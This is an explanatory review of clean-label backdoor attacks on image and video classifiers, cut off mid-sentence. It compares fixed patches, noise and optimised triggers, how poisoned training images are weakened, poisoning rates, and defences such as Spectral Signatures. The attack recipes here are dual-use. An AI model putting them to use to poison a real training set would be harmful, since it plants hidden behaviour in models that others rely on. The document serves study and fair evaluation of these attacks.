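# How the choice of trigger affects clean-label backdoor attacks: Gaussian noise, fixed patches and learned perturbations

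## How a clean-label backdoor is learned, and the three kinds of trigger

In a backdoor attack on an image classifier, the attacker adds a pattern, called the trigger, to a small share of the training images. The trained model classifies ordinary images about as well as one trained on unaltered data, but assigns images that carry the trigger to a target class the attacker chose. In a dirty-label attack, the altered images come from other classes, and the attacker relabels them as the target class. In a clean-label attack, every altered image already belongs to the target class and keeps its correct label, so a person checking the data sees birds labelled "bird", with at most an odd mark in a corner. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, considers the clean-label setting more realistic and notes that it typically requires more altered images.

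How many more depends on what the trigger looks like. Researchers have tried patches of fixed pixels, random noise and patterns computed by optimisation, and the results differ widely.

### Why a correct label leaves the trigger little to do

An image classifier is a function with a large number of adjustable parameters, written θ, that takes in pixel values and returns a probability for each class. Training looks for the parameters that make the average loss over the n training images small:

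θ = arg min (1/n) Σᵢ L(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is its label, and L is the loss, which measures how badly the model does on that image. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. Each training step takes a small random batch of images, computes how each parameter should change to reduce their loss, and changes it slightly in that direction.

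*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) points out that images the model gets wrong have more influence on these steps. Suppose the loss is cross-entropy and an image is labelled "bird". If the model gives bird a probability of 0.99, the loss is 0.01 and the upward push on the bird score is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. If the probability is 0.01, the loss is 4.6 and the push is 0.99, about a hundred times as large.

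If a picture of a truck has a black square in the corner and the false label "bird", the loss stays high until the model gives weight to the square. Everything else in the picture points to "truck", thousands of correctly labelled trucks reinforce that association, and only the square sets the altered trucks apart. When the same square is added to a correctly labelled bird, the loss is close to zero with or without the square once the model recognises birds, so little gradient remains to tie the square to "bird". The trigger can still gain weight early in training, before the model has learned to rely on natural features, or on images whose content is ambiguous.

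Turner and colleagues measured the gap between dirty-label and clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes of 5,000. Adding a corner patch and false labels to just 75 images was enough for a very effective attack. When they added the same kind of patch only to correctly labelled images, even 1,250 of them (a quarter of the class) raised the success rate above 50% for only one of the ten classes. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) also found dirty-label attacks more effective in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. At a poisoning rate of 5%, dirty-label attacks with two different triggers succeeded on 96% and 99% of test images, while a plain clean-label attack succeeded on 26%. However, they trained the dirty-label models with an extra form of data augmentation, so the size of that gap is less certain than its direction.

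The choice of trigger matters under false labels too. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, blended pictures of glasses faintly into falsely labelled faces. With 57 altered images, medium-sized purple sunglasses gave a success rate above 90%, while large black-framed glasses gave 7.25%. With 577 altered images in a dataset of around 600,000, every pattern passed 90%. A false label keeps the loss high until the model learns the trigger, so a modest number of extra images can make up for a pattern that is harder to learn. Under correct labels, the model can mostly reduce the loss without learning the trigger, so success depends much more on the pattern.

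An attacker can make the model more likely to learn the trigger by making the altered images harder to classify from their other features, or by choosing a trigger with high learnability. A trigger has high learnability if the model can link it to the target class even when few images are altered and the trigger is weak.

### A patch, a noise pattern, a learned pattern

Write x for a clean image and x′ for the altered one, with pixel values from 0 to 255. A fixed patch overwrites a small region with the same hand-chosen pixels every time:

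x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·t

Here, t is the pattern and m is the mask, which is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. The multiplication is pixel by pixel. Mask values between 0 and 1 make the pattern see-through. For example, with m = 0.2 everywhere, the result is 80% photograph and 20% trigger. Chen and colleagues used both solid and see-through patterns.

A noise trigger takes its pixel values from a random distribution, often the normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

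t ~ N(μ, σ²), drawn once, then x′ = clip(x + t) or x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·t

The first version, usually with μ = 0, adds the noise to the image and clips the result to the valid range. The second pastes the noise in as a patch. For example, *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) uses a noise patch with mean 127 and standard deviation 30. About 95% of its values fall between 68 and 186, so the patch looks like mid-grey speckle.

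The attacker draws the Gaussian noise once and reuses it on every image, so the trigger, though randomly generated, is as constant as a black square. Fresh noise for each image would give the altered images a common texture but no common arrangement of pixels, which is different and probably harder to learn. In one of Turner and colleagues' side experiments, noise only degrades the image underneath a patch, so that noise is not a trigger.

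A learned trigger comes out of an optimisation. The attacker trains a surrogate model, a stand-in for the victim's model, freezes its parameters θₛ, and searches for a single perturbation δ that lowers the loss towards the target class yₜ on many images at once:

δ = arg min Σᵢ L(xᵢ + δ, yₜ; θₛ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

This search keeps the model's parameters fixed and changes the images, the reverse of ordinary training. The condition on the right limits how much any pixel may change. If the images come from many classes, the result is a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that pushes many different images towards a chosen class in an unpoisoned model. The images can also come from the target class alone, as in *Narcissus* (2022). Restricting the search to the pixels inside a mask produces a learned patch.

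The three names describe different properties of a trigger. "Patch" describes where the trigger sits, while "noise" and "learned" describe where its pixel values come from. Gaussian noise can fill a corner or the whole image, and so can an optimised pattern. A pattern fixed in advance can also cover every pixel. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives such a pattern by finding which one stands out most from the natural variation between images. An experiment that compares a corner patch with a learned perturbation of the whole image therefore changes both where the trigger sits and where its pixel values come from, so it cannot show that optimisation alone caused the difference in results.

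### How strong is a trigger?

For patterns that cover the whole image, the usual limit is the perturbation bound ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel:

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

At ε = 16/255, a pixel of brightness 100 can take any value from 84 to 116. A solid patch generally breaks such a bound because it can turn white pixels black. Patches are limited by area instead. A 3-by-3 patch covers 9 of the 1,024 pixels in a 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 image, or under 1%.

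There is no agreed way to compare the two. Summing the squared changes gives about the same total for moving all 1,024 pixels by 16 levels as for moving nine pixels by 170 levels each, but hardly anyone would call those two images equally suspicious.

Two patterns can differ in visibility even when the same formula blends them into images at the same strength. Chen and colleagues compared a cartoon with a pattern of uniform random pixels. At a blend of 0.2, the cartoon is visible like a watermark, while the random pattern is hard to spot. But the model learned the cartoon more easily. With 115 altered images and a test-time blend of 0.2, the cartoon reached 83% success after training at a blend of 0.02, while the random pattern reached 54% after training at 0.2. Which trigger is better depends on whether they are compared at equal blend or equal visibility to a person.

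An attacker who must hide the trigger in the training data may not need to hide it at test time, and can then apply it more strongly. This test-time amplification can greatly change the success rate, so a rate reported without the test-time strength means little. Chen and colleagues trained on 115 images with the random pattern blended in at 0.2, then varied only the test-time blend. The attack succeeded 1.83% of the time at 0.1, 53.74% at 0.2 and 97.43% at 0.5.

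### How many images?

The poisoning rate is the share of training images that the attacker alters, and it needs a base. Some papers divide by the whole dataset and others by the target class. On CIFAR-10 the two differ by a factor of ten:

| Altered images | Share of the dataset | Share of the target class |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| 75 | 0.15% | 1.5% |
| 500 | 1% | 10% |
| 1,250 | 2.5% | 25% |
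| 5,000 | 10% | 100% |

The last row gives the maximum rate. A clean-label attacker can alter only images in the target class, so the rate can't exceed 10% of a dataset with ten equal classes, and the limit is lower with more classes. Yang and colleagues alter 520 images in a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a larger photograph collection. That is 0.4% of the data but roughly 40% of the target class. In CIFAR-10, 0.4% of the data is 200 images, or 4% of the class.

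Khaddaj and colleagues don't say whether their clean-label poisoning rates are percentages of the target class or of the whole training set. Their 5% could be 250 images or 2,500, which makes their 26% success rate hard to compare with other results.

Poisoning rates can be hard to compare even when papers state what they are a percentage of. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) kept the rate at 1% of the dataset and changed the dataset's size. Attack success varied considerably, with no consistent trend across attacks. It is safest to report the number of altered images, together with the sizes of the class and the dataset.

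### What counts as success, and compared with what

The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. Turner and colleagues define it over all images from other classes:

Pr[ f(T(x)) = yₜ | y ≠ yₜ ]

where f is the trained model, T applies the trigger and y is the true class. The condition after the bar keeps out images that belong to the target class anyway. On ten equal classes, leaving them in could hand an attack that does nothing a score of about 10%.

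Some studies replace that condition with y = s, for a single source class s. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) separates source-specific triggers from source-agnostic ones. If a trigger makes the model classify every cat as a dog but has no effect on the other eight non-target classes, its success rate is 100% from the source class "cat" and 11% over all nine. The single-source figure can also overstate an attack's strength if the source and target classes look alike. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the success of poisoning attacks varies greatly with the pair of classes, and they recommend drawing the pairs at random.

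Papers also define a successful attack differently. Chen and colleagues counted a prediction only if the model gave it a probability above 0.85, which is stricter than taking the class with the highest probability.

None of these rates shows that the poisoning caused the response. To show that, an experiment needs a control that tests the same trigger, at the same strength, on a model trained without any altered images. Khaddaj and colleagues write g(k) for the model's average output on triggered inputs when exactly k training images carry the trigger. The effect of the attack is g(k) − g(0), and one way to measure learnability is how fast g rises with each additional image.

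The term g(0) can be large because some triggers change the predictions of a model that was never poisoned. Pasting a tennis ball into a photograph makes an ordinary ImageNet classifier more likely to predict "tennis ball", and Khaddaj and colleagues cite earlier work in which antlers made CIFAR-10 models more likely to predict "deer". Testing the trigger on an unpoisoned model is essential when the trigger is learned, because it is optimised to change such a model's predictions. If a learned trigger succeeds on 90% of images after poisoning and on 60% before, the altered training images added 30 percentage points.

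Chen and colleagues also tested their poisoned models with wrong keys, which are patterns other than the planted one. The attack success rate was 0%, so the models had associated the target class with something more specific than the presence of any disturbance.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

To isolate the effect of the trigger, an experiment has to fix three other things:

- the strength of the trigger, in training and at test time, with the same bound for whole-image patterns and the same area for patches;
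- the number of altered images, drawn from the same target class in the same dataset;
- the victim's training, meaning the network, the optimiser, the data augmentation, and whether training starts from scratch or from a pretrained model.

Experimental conditions can greatly change an attack's success rate. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack under two sets of conditions, with 500 altered CIFAR-10 images each time. The attack succeeded in 86% of trials in a setting close to the original, with a bound of 16/255, a narrow network and no augmentation. It succeeded in 1% of trials in their common benchmark, which used a bound of 8/255, random crops and flips, and other networks. They also found that patch size correlated strongly with success, and conclude that backdoor attacks can be compared only if their patches are the same size.

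The way the victim trains the network can favour one kind of trigger over another. When Chen and colleagues trained a network from scratch, the cartoon reached 95.70% success with 230 altered images and the random pattern 97.43% with 115. They then retrained only the last layer of a different, pretrained network, keeping each pattern at its earlier strengths. The cartoon now needed 1,154 images, up from 230, to reach 92.70%, while the random pattern reached 99.86% with 11, down from 115. A ranking of triggers from one training setup may therefore not hold in another.

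Chance also affects measured success rates. Schwarzschild and colleagues found papers whose results came from as few as ten trials. If the true success rate is 50%, the standard error is about 16 percentage points with ten independent trials and still 5 points with a hundred.

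## A fixed corner patch and a fixed wave pattern: the first clean-label attacks

Two early clean-label attacks used hand-designed triggers. Turner and colleagues put a small patch in the corner of the image, in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* (2018) and a fuller 2019 version. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, added a faint wave or ramp to the whole image. Both attacks worked, but the patch attack required images that were hard to classify without the patch, and the wave or ramp had to be added to at least a fifth of the target class.

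### The patch alone

Turner and colleagues first showed that a person could easily find a dirty-label attack. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used its loss to rank a CIFAR-10 training set containing 100 falsely labelled images. About 20 of the 100 were among the 300 images with the highest loss, and their labels were plainly wrong.

The simplest way to avoid false labels is to put the same patch only on images of the target class. Turner and colleagues tried this with a 3-by-3 black-and-white pattern from BadNets, the original backdoor attack of 2017. The attack was ineffective with fewer than 300 altered images (6% of the class), and even 1,250 were rarely enough, because the models could learn to classify the images without relying on the patch.

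### Weakening the image under the patch

Turner and colleagues then kept the patch and used two methods to change the images underneath, so that the patch became the easier cue for the model to learn.

One method uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a vector of numbers z into a realistic image G(z). For a target-class image, say a bird, the attacker finds the vector z₁ whose output comes closest to it, and does the same for an image of another class to get z₂. The altered image comes from a point between them:

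x̃ = G((1 − τ)·z₁ + τ·z₂)

At τ = 0 this is the GAN's copy of the bird, and as τ grows the picture moves towards the other class. (The formula in the paper swaps the two weights, but the paper's pictures fit this version.) Turner and colleagues stopped at τ = 0.2, where every image they inspected still matched its label.

The other method is an adversarial perturbation, a small change that makes a trained model misclassify an image:

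x_adv = arg max L(x′, y; θₛ), subject to ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ε

Here y is the correct label and θₛ are the parameters of a surrogate model. The limit was ε = 300, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, shifts each value by about 5 brightness levels. The attacker stamps the patch on after making these changes.

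The trigger is the fixed patch, which is all the attacker adds to test images. Each training image also gets its own adversarial perturbation. This perturbation raises the loss for the target class, whereas a learned trigger lowers it. The attacker raises the loss because the target class is the image's correct class, and the image needs to be a poor example of it. Yang and colleagues class the attack as "learning-based", which is true of how the attacker prepares the images but not of the trigger.

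### Does weakening the images work?

With adversarial perturbations, 75 altered images (1.5% of the class) gave a success rate above 50% for half of the ten classes. The plain patch had no effect with the same number of images. These models were trained without data augmentation, and their accuracy on clean images showed no apparent drop. Larger perturbations made the attack stronger but the labels less plausible. Perturbations computed on a different type of network, trained on a different dataset, were less effective but still clearly better than the plain patch.

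The training loss supports the proposed mechanism. Turner and colleagues altered 300 car images and tracked the model's loss on them with and without the patch. The loss was at least as low as on ordinary images when the patch was present but stayed high throughout training when it was absent, so the model was relying on the patch to classify these images.

Adversarial perturbations worked better than GAN interpolation, especially when the changes were large. Turner and colleagues suggest that interpolation leaves blurry images with few clear features. A model can classify those images by learning only a weak link between patch and class, and the clear features of a real test image then override that link. An adversarial perturbation adds features of a wrong class, so the model has to learn a link strong enough to outweigh them during training. To test this idea, they added Gaussian noise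 to dog images before stamping the patch on. A little noise typically made the attack more effective, while a lot made it ineffective. The best images for the attacker therefore seem to be hard to classify but still full of detail.

Attackers can also look for images that are already hard. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Wicked Oddities*, used a pretrained network to find the target-class images least like the rest of their class, and changed them only by adding the trigger. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet18 network and 250 altered images (5% of the class), the attack succeeded 31% of the time when a BadNets patch was added to randomly chosen images and 90% when it was added to the unusual ones. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the trigger and the number of images were the same.

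Later measurements of Turner and colleagues' attack vary a lot:

- Khaddaj and colleagues measured 59% success on CIFAR-10 with adversarial perturbations at a poisoning rate of 5%, compared with 26% without them. They used more than one kind of trigger across their experiments, so the perturbations may not explain the whole difference.
- *HaS-Nets* (2020), a paper on defences, tested the GAN version with 25% of the target class altered. Before any defence, it succeeded 93% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 61% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing.
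- Luo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers*, measured only 15% on larger photographs, with 5% of the whole dataset altered.

The patch attack also failed on video.

### A fainter patch, and augmented training images

A solid black-and-white patch is easy to see, so Turner and colleagues made it fainter by adding a fixed amount to the image's pixels where the pattern is white and subtracting it where the pattern is black. They tried amounts of 16, 32 and 64 brightness levels on perturbed dog images. The fainter patches no longer worked with 75 altered images, but they did with 300. With 300, success rose each time the amount doubled from 16 to 64, but the full-strength patch did no better than the 64-level one.

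Data augmentation was a bigger problem for the attack. Many training pipelines randomly flip each image and shift it by a few pixels, which can move a corner patch to the other side or cut most of it off. When Turner and colleagues trained with random flips and 2-pixel crops, the one-corner patch became essentially ineffective. This may partly explain why Schwarzschild and colleagues measured a success rate of only 1% in their benchmark, which also used crops and flips.

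Placing the patch in all four corners solved the problem, since part of the trigger stays visible after any flip or crop. Augmentation even raised the success rate of this version. Turner and colleagues conjecture that augmented images are harder to classify, which makes the model rely more on the patch. Without augmentation, the two versions did about equally well, so the improvement probably didn't come from the four-corner trigger covering four times as many pixels.

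They then combined the faintest patch, in all four corners, with augmented training and adversarial perturbations. This attack worked with 300 or more altered images. Wherever the faint patch succeeded on more than 20% of test images, amplifying it to full strength at test time raised success to nearly all of them. The models had learned the pattern better than the faint patch's success rate suggests.

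### A pattern over the whole image

Barni and colleagues added the same signal v to each image they poisoned and made no other change, so that x′ = x + v. They wanted the signal to be sufficient but not necessary for the model to choose the target class. The model doesn't learn the signal if too few images carry it, and it stops learning what the class looks like if too many do. Turner and colleagues saw the second problem when they altered all 5,000 images of a class and the model misclassified that entire class whenever the patch was missing.

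The choice of signal depended on the images. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on a dark background, Barni and colleagues used a ramp that brightens steadily from left to right by up to Δ levels. A ramp is hard to detect in photographs of traffic signs, which have more texture, so there they used a sine wave:

v(i, j) = Δ·sin(2πjf/m)

Here i is the pixel's row, j is its column and m is the image width. With f = 6 and a width of 32 pixels, this gives six faint vertical stripes, each cycle a little over five pixels wide. The strength in training was Δ = 20, which Barni and colleagues describe as almost invisible. The wave's summed squared change equals that of changing nine pixels by about 150 levels each, so by this measure it is not much weaker than a solid 3-by-3 patch.

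On MNIST they trained with a ramp of strength 30 and tested at the same strength or higher. The table gives success rates in per cent for four target digits, first at a test strength of 30 and then at 60:

| Share of the target digit altered | Target 2 | Target 4 | Target 7 | Target 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 77 → 91 | 23 → 34 | 28 → 45 | 67 → 86 |
| 30% | 71 → 88 | 67 → 86 | 49 → 77 | 73 → 88 |
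| 40% | 85 → 96 | 69 → 88 | 70 → 86 | 91 → 99 |

Below 20%, success fell rapidly. Barni and colleagues report no test of the ramp on an unpoisoned network, but the table is a partial substitute. The same ramp made the networks classify most digits as "2", "4", "7" or "9", depending on which class had been altered, and no single unpoisoned network could favour all four so strongly.

The traffic-sign results are weaker than they look because they average only the seven classes, out of fifteen, on which the attack worked best. Barni and colleagues used 16 classes and altered 20% of the target class, or about 200 images. Across four target signs, average success ranged from 26% to 73% at the weakest test signal and from 78% to 93% at the strongest. If the attack failed completely on the eight excluded classes, the 93% average would fall to 43% over all fifteen.

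Barni and colleagues conclude that an attack without false labels must alter ten times as large a share of the images, and cite a dirty-label attack that needed only 1–4%. But the 20–40% of one digit that they altered on MNIST is only about 2–4% of the whole dataset. If the 1–4% refers to the whole dataset, the two attacks altered similar numbers of images. Turner and colleagues provide better evidence that attacks are harder with clean labels, because they tested the same kind of patch on the same dataset with and without false labels.

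### Patch or wave?

The two original papers can't show which trigger is easier to learn, since they used different datasets, networks and numbers of images. Nguyen and colleagues later tested a BadNets patch and the sine wave side by side, with correct labels and randomly chosen, otherwise unmodified images. They used two networks, ResNet18 and VGG19, and attacked one class in each dataset. These are the success rates in per cent, by share of the target class altered:

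| Dataset and network | Trigger | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | Patch | 31 | 45 | 78 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | Wave | 50 | 61 | 78 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | Patch | 63 | 78 | 80 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | Wave | 22 | 46 | 68 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet18 | Patch | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet18 | Wave | 48 | 48 | 49 |
| Traffic signs, VGG19 | Patch | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Traffic signs, VGG19 | Wave | 32 | 34 | 37 |

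On CIFAR-10 the ranking depends on the network. The wave did better on ResNet18 at the two lower rates, and the patch did better on VGG19 at every rate. The plain patch was also far more successful here than in Turner and colleagues' experiments. A model can therefore learn a plain patch from correctly labelled images if there are enough of them. This doesn't overturn the earlier result, because the networks differed and a single target class may be unusually easy.

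The patch barely worked on traffic signs, possibly because these images are easy to classify, so a model gains less accuracy from using the patch. ResNet18 reached 99% accuracy on them, compared with under 95% on CIFAR-10. Choosing unusual images helped only a little, with a best result of 21%.

The wave did much better on traffic signs, but on ResNet18 its success rate hardly changed when the number of altered images quadrupled. Either the model had already learned the wave as well as it could from the smallest set of altered images, or the wave pushes some signs towards the target class even without poisoning. Testing the wave on an unpoisoned model would show which explanation is right.

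Both attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time when Yang and colleagues altered only 20 CIFAR-10 images, with a perturbation bound of 10/255.

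## Static, random and learned triggers on video and high-resolution images

Turner et al. and Barni et al. designed their triggers by hand and tested them on small images. Zhao et al. (2020), in *Clean Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, tested the patch attack on video. Its success rate was 78.2% on CIFAR-10 but only 1.1% on UCF-101, a collection of short clips of human actions. Replacing the fixed patch with a learned patch of the same size raised the success rate on UCF-101 to 82.2%.

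### Why the patch failed on video

Zhao and colleagues list four conditions under which they expect existing backdoor attacks to fail: inputs with more dimensions, high resolution, many classes with few examples each, and correct labels. Their video experiments combine all four. UCF-101 (Soomro, Zamir and Shah, 2012) contains 13,320 clips in 101 classes, or about 130 per class. Each class consists of 25 groups of clips that share features such as the background or actors, so it holds fewer independent examples than its size suggests. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues altered 30 of the 101 training videos in the target class, "apply eye makeup". The same share of a CIFAR-10 class would be about 1,500 images.

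The size of the patch doesn't explain why the fixed patch failed on video. A 20-by-20 patch covers 0.8% of a 224-by-224 video frame, about the same share as Turner and colleagues' 3-by-3 patch covers of a CIFAR-10 image (0.9%). Even at 32 by 32 pixels, or 2% of the frame, it did extremely badly.

Pretraining may have contributed to the patch's failure. Zhao and colleagues started their main victim network, I3D, from weights trained on a larger video collection, then fine-tuned it on 64 frames per clip. Without poisoning, it classified 91.5% of UCF-101 test videos correctly, so a trigger probably had little loss left to reduce. But the patch also failed on HMDB-51, a collection of 6,766 clips in 51 classes, where the network's accuracy was only 63.4%.

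Dirty-label attacks on the same two datasets show that a video network can learn simple triggers. In *Look, Listen, and Attack*, Hammoud, Liu and colleagues (2023) altered 10% of the data, relabelled it as the target class and fine-tuned a pretrained I3D network. A fixed patch in every frame succeeded on 99.63% of UCF-101 videos and 98.89% of HMDB-51 videos. Uniform random noise, which covered the whole frame and differed from frame to frame, was blended into the video and succeeded on 99.44% and 95.95%.

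Hammoud and colleagues therefore reject the conclusion that image backdoors are weak on video, and point out that Zhao and colleagues had tried only visible patches with correct labels. However, Hammoud and colleagues altered 10% of the data, more than thirty times the 0.3% that Zhao and colleagues altered on UCF-101. The false labels and the larger number of altered videos could each account for much of the difference in results.

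### How the learned patch is computed

The learned trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation confined to a small square. Zhao and colleagues computed it on a surrogate model they had trained on clean videos. They repeatedly pasted the current patch on a random batch of videos, calculated how each patch pixel should change to make the target class more probable, and adjusted the pixels slightly. These adjustments accumulate, so the patch gradually comes to work on many different videos. It has separate pixel values for each frame, so it changes as the video plays.

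The surrogates were clean-trained versions of the networks that Zhao and colleagues attacked. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal-Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Video Based Action Recognition*, call it impractical to assume that an attacker has the clean training set. The assumption also affects the comparison between triggers, because a surrogate so close to the victim helps the learned patch but not the fixed or random ones.

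Zhao and colleagues also tried adding one of two adversarial perturbations to the altered videos, under the patch. Both are limited to 16 brightness levels per pixel and, like Turner and colleagues' perturbations, weaken the original content so that the model relies more on the trigger. The targeted version pushes the video towards some other class, often with high confidence. The uniform version pushes the model's output towards equal probabilities for all classes, so that the video has no strong features of any class.

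### Fixed, random and learned patches compared

To separate the effect of the trigger from the effect of weakening the videos, Zhao and colleagues tested each kind of patch with each kind of perturbation. They used I3D, a 20-by-20 patch and 30% of the target class throughout. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Dataset | Perturbation under the patch | Static patch | Random patch | Learned patch |
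|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | None | 0.0 | 2.2 | 61.1 |
| UCF-101 | Targeted | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.2 |
| UCF-101 | Uniform | 0.0 | 1.7 | 76.9 |
| HMDB-51 | None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 69.2 |
| HMDB-51 | Targeted | 1.4 | 4.1 | 81.0 |
| HMDB-51 | Uniform | 0.0 | 0.0 | 81.7 |

Weakening the videos raised the learned patch's success rate by 12 to 21 percentage points but did not make the static patch effective. On CIFAR-10, the same approach had made an ineffective patch work with only 75 altered images. The difference may arise because a large pretrained network can memorise 30 videos from other details, even when their main content is misleading, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

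The result held when Zhao and colleagues repeated the UCF-101 attack on ten target classes, using targeted perturbations with both the static and the learned patch. The static patch succeeded between 0.0% and 3.8% of the time, and the learned patch between 70.2% and 91.3%. For "apply eye makeup", the static patch scored 1.1% here and 0.0% in the table above, apparently under the same settings, so differences of a point or two, including the random patch's 2.2%, mean little.

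The random patch differed from the usual noise trigger because its pixels changed from frame to frame. Zhao and colleagues don't say whether they reused the same sequence of patterns in every video. If they did, the 59-point gap on unweakened UCF-101 videos is a fairly clean measure of what optimisation adds, because the random and learned patches were the same size and both changed over time. If they drew new patterns for each video, the altered videos shared only a random texture, which alone would have made the random patch harder to learn. Either way, the experiment didn't test a single noise pattern that stays the same in every frame and video.

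A larger learned patch worked better. On UCF-101 with I3D, the attack succeeded 61.2% of the time with a patch of 16 by 16 pixels and 93.7% of the time with one of 28 by 28. Zhao and colleagues say the 16-pixel patch covers 0.005% of the image, but it covers 256 of 50,176 pixels, or 0.5%. They seem to have printed the fraction 0.005 as a percentage.

The learned patch worked much less well when the network received a different kind of input from the one the patch was optimised on. Some video models use optical flow, which records how each part of the picture moves between frames. Zhao and colleagues altered 70% of the target class and computed the flow from videos that already contained the patch. The attack succeeded 68.5% of the time on the ordinary colour network, 15.2% on the flow network and 54.7% when they averaged the two networks' outputs. They attribute the drop to the patch having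 been optimised for colour frames. This fits the view that the learned patch succeeds because its pixels suit a particular network, although the flow calculation may also have blurred or distorted the pattern.

### How much of the success came from poisoning?

Poisoning may not account for all of the learned patch's 61.1% success on UCF-101, because the patch might also fool a model trained on unaltered videos. Zhao and colleagues report no test of the patch on a freshly trained, unpoisoned model, so their results can't separate how easily a model learns the patch from the effect the patch has without poisoning.

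Targeted perturbations to the altered training videos raised the attack's success rate from 61.1% to 82.2%. An unpoisoned model's response to the patch can't depend on how the attacker prepares those videos, so their contents must have contributed to the attack. The comparison doesn't show how often the patch would succeed on an unpoisoned model.

Attack success also depended on the poisoning rate. With a 20-by-20 patch, success stayed above 60% when Zhao and colleagues altered between 20% and 70% of the target class, but it fell sharply outside that range, to nearly 0% when they altered the whole class. They suspect that the patch works by imitating the target class's natural features. When few clean videos of the class remain, the model hardly learns those features and relies instead on others that are more salient than the patch.

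This explanation is plausible, and the perturbations may be among those other features. Every altered training video in this experiment had a perturbation as well as the patch, while the test videos had only the patch. A model trained on no clean videos of the class could learn to recognise the perturbation instead of the patch. Repeating the experiment without perturbations would test this.

At the other end of the range, Zhao and colleagues report 68.1% success with 0.001% of the whole dataset altered, which is about an eighth of one video. If that percentage were correct, they would have altered no videos, and the 68.1% would be the missing control. More likely, they again printed a fraction as a percentage and altered 0.1% of the dataset, which is about ten training videos or 10% of the target class. Even that is hard to reconcile with their statement that success drops sharply when less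 than 20% of the class is altered, unless they used a different patch size.

They also write that success stays above 40% when less than 1% of the data is altered. If that means 1% of all of UCF-101, the figure is not very informative, because the target class is only about 1% of the dataset and nearly all of it could have been altered. If it means 1% of the target class, at most one video was altered, and an unpoisoned model would probably reach much of the 40% too.

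Two defences give further clues about what the model learned. Spectral Signatures looks at the network's internal representation of each training example and removes those that stand out from the rest of their class. Zhao and colleagues had it remove 30 of the 101 eye-makeup videos, of which 30 were altered. These are the results:

| What the altered videos carried | Altered videos removed | Clean videos removed |
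|---|---|---|
| Learned patch and perturbation | 28 | 2 |
| Learned patch only | 29 | 1 |
| Perturbation only | 12 | 18 |

Removing videos at random would have caught about nine altered ones, so the perturbation by itself was barely detectable. The learned patch clearly separated the altered videos from the others inside the network, which would also make the patch easy to learn. The static and random patches were not given a matching test, so the table can't show whether a patch must separate videos this way to succeed.

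Neural Cleanse, which examines a trained model, failed to detect the attack. For each class, it reconstructs the smallest pattern that makes the model predict that class, and it flags a class if its pattern is unusually small. The poisoned class didn't stand out because, as Zhao and colleagues explain, the patterns reconstructed for the other classes affect the network in much the same way as the learned patch. The model therefore responds to such patterns even for unpoisoned classes, which makes a test on an unpoisoned model more important.

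Random cropping, rotation and sampling of frames during training reduced the learned patch's success rate from 82.2% to 56.3% under otherwise similar settings. Even with this augmentation, the learned patch did far better than the static patch did without it.

### Noise over the whole photograph

Zhao and colleagues also tested still photographs, using a dataset with 20 classes and about 400 images per class, a ResNet50 network and a 30-by-30-pixel patch covering 1.8% of the image. The learned patch again worked better than the fixed one for the five target classes they tried. They did not include a random patch in this test, but Luo and colleagues later compared a fixed square, random noise and learned triggers on photographs.

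Luo and colleagues used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with about 1,000 training images per class. They altered 5% of all the images, or about half of the target class, "gas pump". They then fine-tuned a ResNet18 for one pass through the data. The network had already been trained on ImageNet, which includes these ten classes. It trained on each altered image only once, which probably favours triggers that need little learning.

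The fixed trigger was a 50-by-50 square in the corner, placed on images that Luo and colleagues had first weakened with an adversarial perturbation of up to 16/255. The noise trigger was one random pattern over the whole image, limited to 40/255. The learned triggers also covered the whole image, with limits of 25/255 and 30/255. Luo and colleagues also varied the share of altered images from 1% to 10% of the dataset, and the last column gives the highest success rate they report for a trigger, where they report one:

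| Trigger | Limit per pixel | Success at 5% | Highest success at any rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner square on weakened images | None | 15.03% | 19.05% |
| Random noise over the whole image | 40/255 | 41.29% | 46.01% |
| Learned, different for each image | 25/255 | 95.49% | – |
| Learned, different for each image | 30/255 | 98.98% | 98.98% |

As on video, perturbing the images to make them harder to classify did not make the fixed square effective. The perturbation alone fooled the network on 95.69% of images, but the square's attack success rate was still only 15.03%. Pretraining is a plausible explanation, since both experiments used it and Turner and colleagues' original successful attack on CIFAR-10 did not.

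The noise did much better than the square, but it also covered the whole image, so the experiment can't show whether the random pixel values or the larger area made the difference. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, random pixels that filled only a small patch did no better than a fixed pattern.

The learned triggers beat the noise even though the noise was stronger. Luo and colleagues report a peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of the average change to an image, and it can be converted back into brightness levels:

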